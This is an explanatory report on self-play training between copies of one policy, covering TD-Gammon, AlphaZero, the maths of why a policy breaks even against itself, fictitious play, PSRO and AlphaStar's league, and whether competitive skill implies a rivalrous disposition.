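# Self-play between identical policies: how copies learn to compete, and whether the rivalry carries over

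## What is self-play, and how can identical policies be in conflict?

Self-play is a training method in which one program plays every side of a game and learns from the results. In chess, for instance, a neural network (a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights) receives the board and picks a move for White. The same network, with the same weights, then receives the new board and picks a move for Black. If White wins, White scores +1 and Black scores −1, and a training procedure uses both results to adjust the shared weights before the next game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program of this kind that reached superhuman strength.

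So one network has both won and lost the same game, which is possible because it played both sides and each side gets its own score.

### Players, rewards and games

In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a number called the reward, such as +1 for checkmate. The training procedure then changes the program's policy so that it will receive more reward on average. A policy is the rule that maps what the program observes to the probabilities of its actions. For example, a chess policy might open by moving the king's pawn 60% of the time and the queen's pawn 30% of the time. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and a copy is another instance running the same weights.

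A seat is one player's position in a game, such as White or Black in chess. Each seat has its own observations (a poker player sees only one hand of private cards) and its own reward. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a game with several learners as one in which each agent receives its own observation, acts, and collects its own reward, with the goal of maximising the expected sum of its rewards over time. A reward is self-regarding if it counts only the outcome of the seat that receives it. The survey's definition allows different agents to run the same policy.

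Games differ in how the rewards of their seats are related. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, as in chess, where a win scores +1, a loss −1, and a draw 0 for both players. In a common-interest game, every seat receives the same reward, as when two people carry a sofa through a doorway. Most situations in life fall between these two, and game theorists call them mixed-motive games. Two drivers merging into one lane each want to go first, but neither wants a crash. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither did.

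In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each choose rock, paper and scissors with equal probability are in equilibrium, because every strategy earns zero on average against such an opponent.

### Three senses of "identical"

Two players may be called identical because they run the same weights, or because the same reward function applies to each from its own point of view. The word may also mean that the same outcome gives both players the most reward. Copies playing chess against each other are identical in the first two senses but not the third.

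The reason lies in the word "I". The instruction "I win" is the same sentence in either seat, but in White's seat it refers to Black's king being trapped and in Black's seat to White's. "White wins" refers to one outcome regardless of who reads it. The two instructions give the copies very different rewards:

| How the game ends | "I win", White's seat | "I win", Black's seat | "White wins", White's seat | "White wins", Black's seat |
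|---|---|---|---|---|
| White checkmates | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Draw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black checkmates | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

If both copies are rewarded when White wins, the copy playing Black would do best by helping White checkmate it. Chess-problem composers have long set puzzles on these terms, called helpmates. The rules of chess and the copies' starting weights could be the same as when each copy is rewarded for its own win, so changing the reward is enough to turn opponents into partners.

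*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) makes the same distinction without reference to copies. Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win have symmetric objectives, but they don't share a goal. Teammates who win the prize together or not at all do share one, because they have identical preferences over outcomes.

In a symmetric zero-sum game, a policy breaks even on average against a copy of itself. Let u(a, b) be the average reward of a player who uses policy a against an opponent who uses policy b. Because the game is symmetric, the same function applies to both players, and because it is also zero-sum, u(a, b) = −u(b, a). If both players use policy p, then u(p, p) = −u(p, p), so u(p, p) must be zero. (Chess is not quite symmetric, since White moves first, but assigning colours at random makes it so.) Even when copies break even on average, every individual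 game can still have a winner and a loser. Two copies of the rock-paper-scissors policy above will draw a third of their rounds, and one of them will lose each of the others, because each copy samples its move independently even though both have the same weights and probabilities.

Designers have to attach the reward to a seat because the network's total reward across both seats of a zero-sum game is always zero, however well or badly it plays. A training procedure that used only the total would have nothing to learn from. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) proves one version of this for GRPO, a common method of training language models. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and the procedure makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose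 that each answer contains a strategy for both players, and that the procedure scores the answer once in each role. An answer that earns r in one role earns −r in the other. The group's average is then zero, and the two scores push each answer's probability up and down equally, so the model learns nothing from the game.

This is a fault of one careless implementation and goes away when the training procedure treats the roles separately. SPIRAL, a 2025 system that trains a language model on turn-based zero-sum games, treats them this way. According to *Stratagem* (2026), both players share a single policy, but the model is told which player it is before each turn, and the training procedure compares each result with a separate baseline for that role in that game.

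### Copies, past selves and populations

Researchers use "self-play" for several arrangements, and in some of them the opponent is not a copy. In pure self-play, every seat holds the latest version of the policy. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) describes this as the oldest and simplest scheme. AlphaZero works this way, but its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, did not. According to Silver and colleagues, the best player so far generated all of AlphaGo Zero's training games, and a newer version replaced it only after beating it by a margin of 55%.

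Many systems train a policy against both current copies of itself and earlier versions. OpenAI Five, which learned the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its latest weights and 20% against past versions, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Zhang and colleagues count both as self-play. How similar a past version is to the current policy depends on its age, since one from ten updates ago is nearly a copy, while one from the first day of training may play very badly.

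Opponents are less alike in population-based training, where several policies learn independently, each with its own weights. *TStarBot-X* (2020) notes that their objectives may differ as well. AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program, learned in a league, which draws opponents from a growing pool of current, past and specialist policies. Two members of a league may have little in common.

In all of these arrangements, the learner can treat its opponent as part of the environment, like the rules or the dice. *TStarBot-X* explains that this is possible once the training procedure has picked the opponent, and that ordinary single-player learning methods then apply. This report uses "naive self-play" to mean self-play in which the learner in each seat maximises its own reward and treats the other seats as fixed. Each learner therefore treats its copy as part of the environment that makes winning harder.

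### From checkers to language models

Self-play is almost as old as machine learning. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that scored positions by a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent. The program could play both sides of the game, which Samuel found especially good in the early stages of learning. But he called his attempts to have it adjust its weighted sum while playing both sides "relatively unsuccessful".

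He then split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its scoring after every move, while Beta kept the same scoring throughout a game. If Alpha won or was ahead at the end, Beta received Alpha's current scoring system, so the two began the next game as copies and diverged as Alpha learned. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark. After a set number of black marks, usually three, the program treated Alpha's learning as having gone wrong and set its largest feature weight to zero to force a substantial change in its scoring. Alpha was therefore learning against an earlier version of itself, often a very recent one, which is still a standard arrangement.

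Later examples of self-play include Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon for backgammon in the 1990s, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar in 2019. *SPADE* (2026), which traces part of this history, adds Cicero, which combined a language model with strategic reasoning in the board game Diplomacy. Later work made language models the players. In 2024, SPAG had a model play a word game called Adversarial Taboo with a zero-sum objective, and SPIRAL followed a year later. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) treats conversational games between language models as zero-sum contests, again with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and *GameSmith* (2026) is about scaling up the method with synthesised games.

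People now also use the term "self-play" more loosely. *SPADE* applies it to some methods in which a language model grades its own answers and learns from the grades. The model has no opponent in these methods, so they don't raise the questions about rivalry between copies.

### Conflict and miscoordination

Copies can get in each other's way without being in conflict. If two copies of a delivery robot meet in a corridor and both move to the same side to get past, they have miscoordinated, because their actions clash even though their goals are compatible. Two copies that try to use the only charging point are in conflict, because one can charge only if the other goes without.

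Hammond and colleagues tested whether a shared goal is enough for two agents to coordinate. They fine-tuned one language model on American driving rules, which in their set-up have drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which have drivers pull to the left. Both models had the goal of clearing a path for an ambulance. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the fine-tuning. The researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting rules, so the failure rate doesn't indicate how often real systems would collide, but it does show that agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. "Everyone keeps left" and "everyone keeps right" are both Nash equilibria, and each is a convention, one of several equally good ways of coordinating that works only if the partner uses it too.

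Whether talking helps is a fair test of whether two copies have a coordination problem or a conflict of interest. If the robots in the corridor can speak, one can announce "I'll go left" and the problem is solved, since neither has any reason to lie or to ignore the announcement. Talking doesn't help two copies playing rock-paper-scissors. A player who truthfully announced "rock" would let the other win the round, so the listener has no reason to believe the announcement.

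Hammond and colleagues define "conflict" as a failure in a mixed-motive game, meaning an outcome that the players could have changed so that at least one did better and none did worse. This definition excludes chess and other zero-sum games, because one side can do better only if the other does worse. Here the word has its ordinary meaning of opposed aims, so chess between copies is the purest case, and one that the designers intended.

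### Competence and disposition

A policy that has played a million games against itself has become good at something, but it hasn't necessarily become hostile. Its skill is strategic competence, the ability to find actions that serve a given objective against other agents. Hostility is a matter of disposition, which is what an agent tends to pursue towards others when it has a choice.

Samuel's program shows the difference between skill and aim unusually well, because the two sat in different places in the code. The program adjusted 16 features for itself, but it could not change the piece-advantage feature, which defined the task. Samuel remarked that if the experimenter reversed that feature's sign, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and that learning would only make it better at doing so. The program's look-ahead also assumed that the opponent would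 always try to minimise the program's score. This expectation of hostility is sound in checkers, but it is a method for choosing moves, not evidence of ill will.

A modern neural network has no single term whose sign one could flip. Training spreads both skills and aims over the same weights, and one can't tell them apart by reading the code. Hammond and colleagues still distinguish the two, listing cooperative dispositions, such as an aversion to unequal outcomes, separately from the capabilities that cooperation needs. They name vengefulness and a bias towards zero-sum thinking as dispositions that make conflict more likely.

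Asking whether self-play worked can mean asking three things: whether the policy plays its game well, whether it plays well with strangers who don't share its habits, and whether it has come to treat others as rivals in situations nothing like the game. Skill at a zero-sum game is poor evidence of general rivalry, because playing such a game well requires treating the opponent as a rival. Suppose a rivalrous player wants a larger lead even if that lowers its own score. Offered a choice between five points each and four for itself with one for the other player, it takes the four, while a player who cares only about its own score takes the five. In chess, the two would choose the same moves, since every point one side gains is lost by the other.

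## How does one policy learn to beat itself?

In self-play, the result of each game has to change the shared weights so that the policy gets better at playing both White and Black, even though any gain for one side is a loss for the other. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, did this with one small neural network and one learning rule, so it is easier to follow than later systems.

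### TD-Gammon

Backgammon is a race with dice. Two players move their checkers in opposite directions along a track, and the first to take them all off the far end wins. A player who lands on an opponent's lone checker sends it back to the beginning. Gerald Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), described a network that took a position as input and estimated White's probability of winning.

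The program used this estimate of White's chances to choose moves for both players. On each turn it tried every legal move, then played the one that led to the highest estimate for White or the lowest for Black. Since one of the players must win, lowering White's chances is the same as raising Black's. Both players therefore used the same weights and differed only in whether the program chose the highest or lowest estimate.

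The estimates were worthless at first, because the weights were random. Tesauro improved them with temporal-difference learning, a method Richard Sutton had proposed in 1988, which moves each estimate towards the next one instead of moving them all towards the game's final result. Suppose the network gives White a 55% chance of winning and, one move later, a 70% chance. The later estimate is closer to the end of the game and probably more accurate, so training adjusts the weights to raise the earlier one a little. Some of the rise may just be due to a lucky roll, but luck evens out over many games, and the estimate for a position should come to match the average of those that follow it.

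The full rule gives the change in the weights w after each move:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1, …, t

Here Y(t) is the network's estimate for the position at time t, and ∇Y(k) is the gradient of the estimate for position k, the direction in which changing the weights would raise that estimate fastest. The learning rate α, which Tesauro set to 0.1, keeps each step small. The sum spreads the correction over earlier positions, and λ controls how quickly it fades. With Tesauro's value of 0.7, the most recent position receives the full correction, the one before it 70%, and the one before that 49%.

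After the last move there is no next estimate, so the procedure uses the result instead, with z = 1 if White has won and z = 0 if Black has. Every other correction compares two of the network's own estimates. The rule makes the estimates more accurate without favouring either player, and the copies compete only when the program chooses a move.

Tesauro had reasons to doubt that this would work. When the network's estimates change, its moves change too, and the new moves change the probabilities it is supposed to estimate. Existing theory did not establish whether the estimates would settle, or whether they might settle on values that were consistent with the network's own play but far from optimal. The first games were also unpromising. With random weights choosing moves for both sides, they often lasted hundreds or even thousands of turns, compared with 50 or 60 when both sides play decently.

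*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that a backgammon network learned elementary tactics, such as hitting exposed checkers, within the first few thousand games of self-play, and more sophisticated ideas after several tens of thousands. Tesauro tested the networks against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program that human beginners beat about 40% of the time and experts about 75%. An untrained network won about 1% of its games against Gammontool. The best network given only the raw board position won 66.2% after 200,000 games of self-play, which took two weeks on an IBM workstation.

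Tesauro also trained networks on more than 15,000 positions from expert games. The best of these won only 59.4% against Gammontool, and it lost to the best self-taught network by 45% to 55% over 10,000 games. Tesauro suggested this was because a network that imitates experts may steer into complicated positions it cannot handle, while one that learns from its own play at least learns to handle the positions its own strategy leads to.

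The versions that played the world's best players used features that Tesauro had designed by hand for an earlier program, such as the strength of a blockade. From version 2.0, they also looked a move further ahead. One network with these features trained for over 300,000 games and won 13 of 31 against Bill Robertie, a two-time world champion. Tesauro later reported that version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against Robertie and two other leading players, and that version 2.0 lost 7 points over 38 games at the 1992 World Cup. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session with Robertie by one point.

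Luck with the dice strongly affects scores over a few dozen games, so these scores alone could not establish that TD-Gammon played almost as well as the champions. Its influence on how they played is better evidence. For some 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls by moving a single checker to an exposed point, a risky play called slotting. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost checkers higher. A few top players tried this and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition.

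The network played this well even though its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which is more than the usual difference between a good move and a slightly worse one. Tesauro's explanation was that the positions a player chooses between on a given turn are very similar, so the network misjudged them all by about the same amount and still ranked them correctly.

Tesauro also thought the dice had helped. They pushed the games into many different positions and made sure even random play eventually produced a winner. In a game without chance, a program that plays only itself might see a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy, because its copy never plays the moves that would expose it. He expected such games to need another source of randomness.

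### AlphaZero

Chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go have no dice, but AlphaZero's designers added randomness. They added noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, and during training the program picked its moves at random, with weighted probabilities, instead of always playing the top-ranked one. The larger difference from TD-Gammon is that AlphaZero searched many moves ahead and then trained its network to reproduce the search results.

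Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), write the network as (p, v) = f_θ(s). The network, with weights θ, takes a position s and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

TD-Gammon's estimate always referred to White, but AlphaZero's v refers to whichever player is about to move. The input follows the same convention. In their 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues describe the board as "oriented to the perspective of the current player", with one set of grids for the mover's pieces and another for the opponent's, whichever colour the mover is playing. The network also receives the mover's colour as a separate input, because chess is not quite the same game for White and Black.

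The value v refers to the player whose turn it is. If White tries a move and the network gives the resulting position v = +0.4, the position favors Black, who moves next, so the move is worth −0.4 to White. The search therefore flips the sign at every turn as it passes a value back along a line of moves. Without the flip, each copy would pick the moves that most helped its opponent, and AlphaZero would be training for something like Samuel's give-away checkers.

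Before each move in training, the program ran 800 simulations from the current position. A simulation follows a line of moves, and at each step it favours moves that have a high average value for the player making them, that the network rates as likely, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search uses this estimate to update the average of each move that led there, with the sign set by which player made the move. Later simulations increasingly choose good moves. The search then converts the number of simulations that began with each move into a new list of probabilities, π. If 480 of the 800 simulations began with one move, 240 with a second and 80 with a third, π is 60%, 30% and 10%.

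These probabilities are usually better than the network's first guess p, because they account for what happens several moves later. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* calls the search a "policy improvement operator" for this reason, provided the value estimates are accurate enough.

The network can then learn from the search by training p towards π. The next search starts from a better guess and produces a better π. The same paper, from 2023, describes this loop as policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

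The program stores π for each position as soon as the search ends, but it can add the result, z, only after the game is over. It then labels every position from the point of view of the player to move, as the pseudocode in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) shows. If White wins, positions with White to move get z = +1 and those with Black to move get z = −1. If the game is a draw, every position gets z = 0.

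Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. If the network predicts v = 0.2 and the player to move wins, the error is 0.8² = 0.64. If that player loses, it is 1.2² = 1.44. The term −πᵀ log p is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. In the example above, where π is 60%, 30% and 10%, this term is about 1.09 if the network's probabilities are 30%, 50% and 20%, and about 0.90 if they match π exactly. The last term penalizes large weights, and the constant c sets how strongly.

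This loss trains the network to predict results and imitate the search, but doesn't directly reward winning. The search looks for winning moves for whichever player is to move. AlphaGo Zero had worked in much the same way. Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan write in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that "AlphaGo becomes its own teacher". AlphaGo Zero won by 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion.

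AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in about nine hours, using thousands of specialised chips. In their 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues report that it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It had never played Stockfish in training. It also discovered the most common human openings and played them often, though it had not trained on any human games.

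### Why a policy's score against its copy cannot guide training

The most direct way to train a policy would seem to be to change the weights so as to raise its average payoff against its copy. In a symmetric zero-sum game, however, a policy always breaks even against itself. If u(θ₁, θ₂) is the average payoff of weights θ₁ against weights θ₂, then u(θ, θ) = 0 for every θ, and a graph of u(θ, θ) would be flat. The slope of a flat graph is zero:

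d/dθ u(θ, θ) = ∂₁u + ∂₂u = 0

Here ∂₁u is the effect on u of changing only the first player's weights, and ∂₂u is the effect of changing only the second player's, both measured where the two players are copies. Their sum is the total derivative, the effect of making the same change to both. It is zero because any change that helps the first player helps its copy by the same amount, and the copy's gain is the first player's loss.

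But either effect can be large by itself, so training uses ∂₁u, which shows how one player could do better if its opponent didn't change. *GameSmith*, for instance, defines its objective separately for each seat and holds the copy's policy fixed while calculating the update.

When the two players are copies of one policy, the updates from their two seats reinforce each other, even though one player's gain is the other's loss. Each update follows the effect of a player's own weights on its own payoff. The second player's payoff is u(θ₂, θ₁), so this effect is ∂₁u for both copies, and the updates add to 2∂₁u. They would cancel only if the procedure also counted how each player's improvement hurts the other.

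### A game of attack

A very small game makes the calculation concrete. Two players each decide whether to attack. A player who attacks while the other does not takes one point from it, and otherwise no points change hands. Let p be the probability that the first player attacks and q the probability that the second does. (This p is a single number, unlike AlphaZero's list of move probabilities.) The first player's average payoff is

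u(p, q) = p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q

If the players are copies, then p = q and each earns 0 on average, whatever p is, so the total derivative is 0. But the partial derivative with respect to p is 1, so a player whose opponent stays the same always gains by attacking more often. The second player earns q − p, and the partial derivative of that payoff with respect to q is also 1.

Suppose that the policy starts with a 20% chance of attacking and that each seat's update adds 10 percentage points. Because both updates go to the same policy, the probability rises by 20 points at a time:

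| Updates so far | Probability of attacking | Average payoff against its current copy | Average payoff against the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |

By the end of training, both copies attack every time, and each still averages zero. Each seat's update makes it better at beating its copy, but the copies share weights, so both have improved equally by the next game and neither gains a lasting advantage. The escalation doesn't lower their scores in this game, since they would have averaged zero anyway, but the same calculation in the prisoner's dilemma leaves both copies worse off.

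A real training procedure has no access to the formula p − q and has to rely on the results of games. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of training methods, make a player's actions more likely after a good result and less likely after a bad one. In a round where one copy attacks and the other does not, the attacker wins a point, so the procedure makes attacking more likely. The other copy loses a point, so the procedure makes *not* attacking less likely. Both changes move the shared policy toward attacking.

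If each copy attacks with probability p, exactly one of them attacks in a fraction 2p(1 − p) of rounds. In those rounds, the attacker's experience contributes 1/p to the update and the other copy's contributes 1/(1 − p). The remaining rounds have zero reward and contribute nothing. The average update is therefore 2p(1 − p) × [1/p + 1/(1 − p)] = 2, which matches the sum of the two partial derivatives in the derivation.

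TD-Gammon and AlphaZero make the same kind of one-sided improvement move by move, without calculating ∂₁u. TD-Gammon picks the move it estimates is best for the player whose turn it is, assuming both sides continue to play as they do now. AlphaZero's search also looks for better replies by the opponent, but each choice within the search still serves only the player making it. The network that learns from these choices plays both sides.

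### What the new policy can beat

After an update, the policy cannot beat its current copy on average, but it should beat the version it has just replaced. Write g for ∂₁u and suppose that the update adds a small multiple of it, ηg, to the weights. The new policy's average payoff against the old one is then approximately

u(θ + ηg, θ) ≈ η‖g‖²

This is positive unless g is zero, as it is for the equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors. When g is zero, no small change to the weights gives a first-order gain against the copy.

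Designers therefore have to measure progress against opponents other than the current copy. Tesauro used Gammontool and human experts, and the AlphaZero team rated successive versions in games against each other and against programs such as Stockfish. The formula guarantees an advantage only over the previous version, and only for small steps. Each version can beat the one before it while the latest still loses to a much older one, just as a policy that moves from rock to paper to scissors would lose to its original rock.

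## Why do self-play systems also train against past selves and specialist opponents?

A policy that trains only against its latest copy can keep beating the version before it and get no better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, it would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Designers try to prevent this by also training it against earlier versions of itself, and sometimes against other policies trained to look for its weaknesses.

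### Equilibrium and average play

No opponent can beat the equilibrium policy in rock-paper-scissors on average. John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has an equilibrium of this kind, a result known as the minimax theorem. Let A be the table of the first player's payoffs, and let x and y be the probabilities with which the two players choose their strategies. Then

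max_x min_y xᵀAy = min_y max_x xᵀAy = v

The left side is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee against an opponent who knows x and replies as well as possible. The middle is the lowest average payoff to which the second player can hold the first. By the theorem, these are equal, and v, the value of the game, is the amount they share. In a symmetric game v is 0, so an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against every opponent, including those it never trained against. A policy's exploitability is the average amount it loses to the best possible opponent. Always playing rock has an exploitability of one point per round.

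In 1951 George Brown published fictitious play, a procedure for finding an equilibrium. At each step, each player makes the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has played so far, rather than to its latest move. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the exploitability of the players' average strategies shrinks to zero, according to *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022).

Suppose both players start with rock and switch moves whenever two replies are equally good. They play rock once, paper twice and scissors three times, then continue in runs of three. After 15 steps, each has played rock 4 times, paper 5 times and scissors 6 times, and the best reply to that mixture wins 1/15 of a point per round. After 150 steps, the best reply wins 1/150. But on any single step the players choose one move with certainty, and an opponent who knew the move in advance could beat it every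 time. Robinson's theorem covers only the average strategy, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the latest one.

Averaging a simple cycle isn't enough either. If a win with rock were worth two points, the equilibrium would be to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who replies only to the latest move would still cycle through all three equally, and always playing rock would win a third of a point per round on average against an equal mix of the three.

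Fictitious play can also converge very slowly. Robinson's proof bounds the error after t steps by a multiple of t^(−1/(m+n−2)), where m and n are the numbers of strategies. With three strategies each, halving this bound takes 16 times as many steps. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was t^(−1/2), which would require only four times as many. Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan refuted a strong version in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but their example depended on how players broke ties between equally good replies. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025), Wang constructed a game with ten strategies each and no ties after the first step, in which the error falls no faster than t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) proves that the exponent can be arbitrarily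 close to zero.

Other methods find an equilibrium by minimising regret, the difference between what a player earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout. Suppose each player's average regret is at most ε and the first player has averaged u points per round. Then no fixed strategy could have earned the first player more than u + ε against the second player's average play. By the same reasoning, no reply could have held the first player's average play below u − ε. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by abandoning its average strategy. This argument relies on the game being zero-sum: one player's gain is the other's loss, so u determines both players' scores. The guarantee for fictitious play also fails outside zero-sum games. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a variant of rock-paper-scissors, found by Lloyd Shapley,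 in which fictitious play never converges.

With neural networks, a designer could play the average strategy by storing every past version and picking one at random for each game. Most designers want a single strong policy, so they train it against the past versions.

### Training against past selves

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, compared different ways of choosing these opponents. They trained simulated bodies, a two-legged humanoid and a four-legged "ant", to wrestle in a sumo ring. At iteration v of training, the opponent was a version from a random point between δv and v. With δ = 1 the policy always met its latest version, and with δ = 0 it could meet any version since the start. The researchers then had the resulting policies wrestle each other:

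| Versions used as opponents | Humanoid's average win rate | Ant's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest only (δ = 1) | 25% | 34% |
| Last fifth of training (δ = 0.8) | 40% | 36% |
| Last half of training (δ = 0.5) | 63% | 36% |
| All of training (δ = 0) | 35% | 50% |

Training against the latest version alone gave the worst result for both bodies, though only barely for the ant. The researchers suggest that very old opponents were little use to the humanoid because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, while an untrained ant is still an obstacle in a small ring. (Their sumo was not strictly zero-sum, since a draw cost both wrestlers as much as a loss.)

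The benefit of training against past selves depends on the game. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row board game, a policy trained against random past selves won about 46% of its games against one trained only on its latest self. In a simulated sumo game the figure was 49%, which is within the margin of error of 50%.

Past selves are also limited because they all come from one training run, and sampling more of them can't change that. Bansal and colleagues found that policies trained for a long time became good against their particular opponents but did worse against policies from runs with a different random seed. When the researchers trained three humanoid policies together, each playing the others as well as itself, the best of the three clearly beat the best policy from separate self-play runs. Training ant policies together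 made little difference.

### Building a pool of best responses

A designer who keeps a pool of opponents has to decide how often to use each one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, treated this choice as a game in itself. In their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each "move" in this larger game is a whole trained policy. The procedure repeats four steps:

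1. Play the policies in the pool against each other and record the average results in a table.
2. Use the table to calculate a mixture, meaning a probability of using each policy.
3. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the pool.

Several older methods are special cases that differ only in the mixture. If the mixture contains only the most recent finished policy, the procedure cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. If it gives all earlier policies equal weight, the procedure is fictitious play. If it is a Nash equilibrium of the table, the procedure is the double oracle algorithm, which finds an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

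In rock-paper-scissors, a double oracle that starts with rock adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of this two-policy pool is to play paper every time. The best reply to that is scissors, which the algorithm adds next. With all three moves in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can improve on it. The algorithm had to include every strategy in the game to reach this equilibrium, which would be infeasible in a game as large as chess. Lanctot and colleagues point to evidence that far fewer are enough in many games.

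They also showed that policies trained against one partner can do much worse with another. They trained pairs of policies at laser tag, where a player scores by hitting the other with a beam, then swapped partners between runs that differed only in their random seed. After the swap, the average combined score fell by 34.2% on one small map and by 71.7% on a larger one. With a faster approximation of PSRO, it fell by 5.5% and 15.0%. Each player had its own network, so the experiment doesn't show how much the score would fall for copies with shared weights.

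A policy that is hard to exploit may win less against weak players than a more exploitable one. In a six-card version of poker, Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with a form of fictitious play for neural networks. Fictitious play was less exploitable, but PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents, presumably because its policies had trained specifically to exploit others' mistakes. Researchers are still developing PSRO, and *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate the policies.

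### The AlphaStar league

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. Each player chooses one of three races with different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained AlphaStar to play it, first by imitating 971,000 human games and then by reinforcement learning in a league. The league's 12 learning policies trained for 44 days and regularly added frozen copies of themselves as opponents, almost 900 in all.

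Three of the learners were main agents, one for each race. These were the policies the researchers wanted to make strong, and they trained without ever being reset. Another three were main exploiters, which trained to beat the main agents. A main exploiter entered the pool once it had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or when it reached its time limit. It then restarted from the weights learned from human games. The remaining six were league exploiters, which trained to find strategies that would beat every policy in the league. They entered the pool on similar terms, with a 25% chance of a reset each time.

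Vinyals and colleagues matched main agents with past players using a method they call prioritised fictitious self-play. If x is the main agent's probability of beating an opponent, its chance of facing that opponent is proportional to (1 − x)^p, where a larger p puts more weight on hard opponents. Suppose p is 2 and a main agent beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it faces them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. Under ordinary fictitious play, it would play a third of these games against the player it beats 90% of the time.

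A main agent that is struggling, or a main exploiter that rarely wins, needs easier opponents. For these agents, the league weighted each possible opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the learner's probability of beating that opponent. This weight is largest for an opponent the learner beats half the time.

Main agents played 50% of their games against past players of every type and 35% against current main agents. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that they could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, these games were used for more self-play. Each of the three races had its own main agent policy, so a main agent playing a current main agent faced a copy of itself only when both had the same race.

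The researchers tested these choices in a smaller set-up with one race and one map. They compared four ways of training main agents without exploiters:

| Opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

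The ratings use a scale on which a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in "elite" bot scores 603. The policy trained by pure self-play was almost as strong as the one trained on the best mixture, but at a typical point in training it beat at least one of its past versions less than half the time. Training against past selves made the policy far more consistent but added little to its rating.

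Exploiters raised the rating more. Adding main exploiters to the best mixture raised it from 1,540 to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The researchers also compared whole leagues, each using its best mixture of players, and the same additions raised the score from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

In AlphaStar's full league, the later main agents consistently beat the earlier ones. Among the players of one race, the researchers counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter and around 200 that included only main agents. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, although those games didn't test whether someone who played them repeatedly could learn to exploit them.

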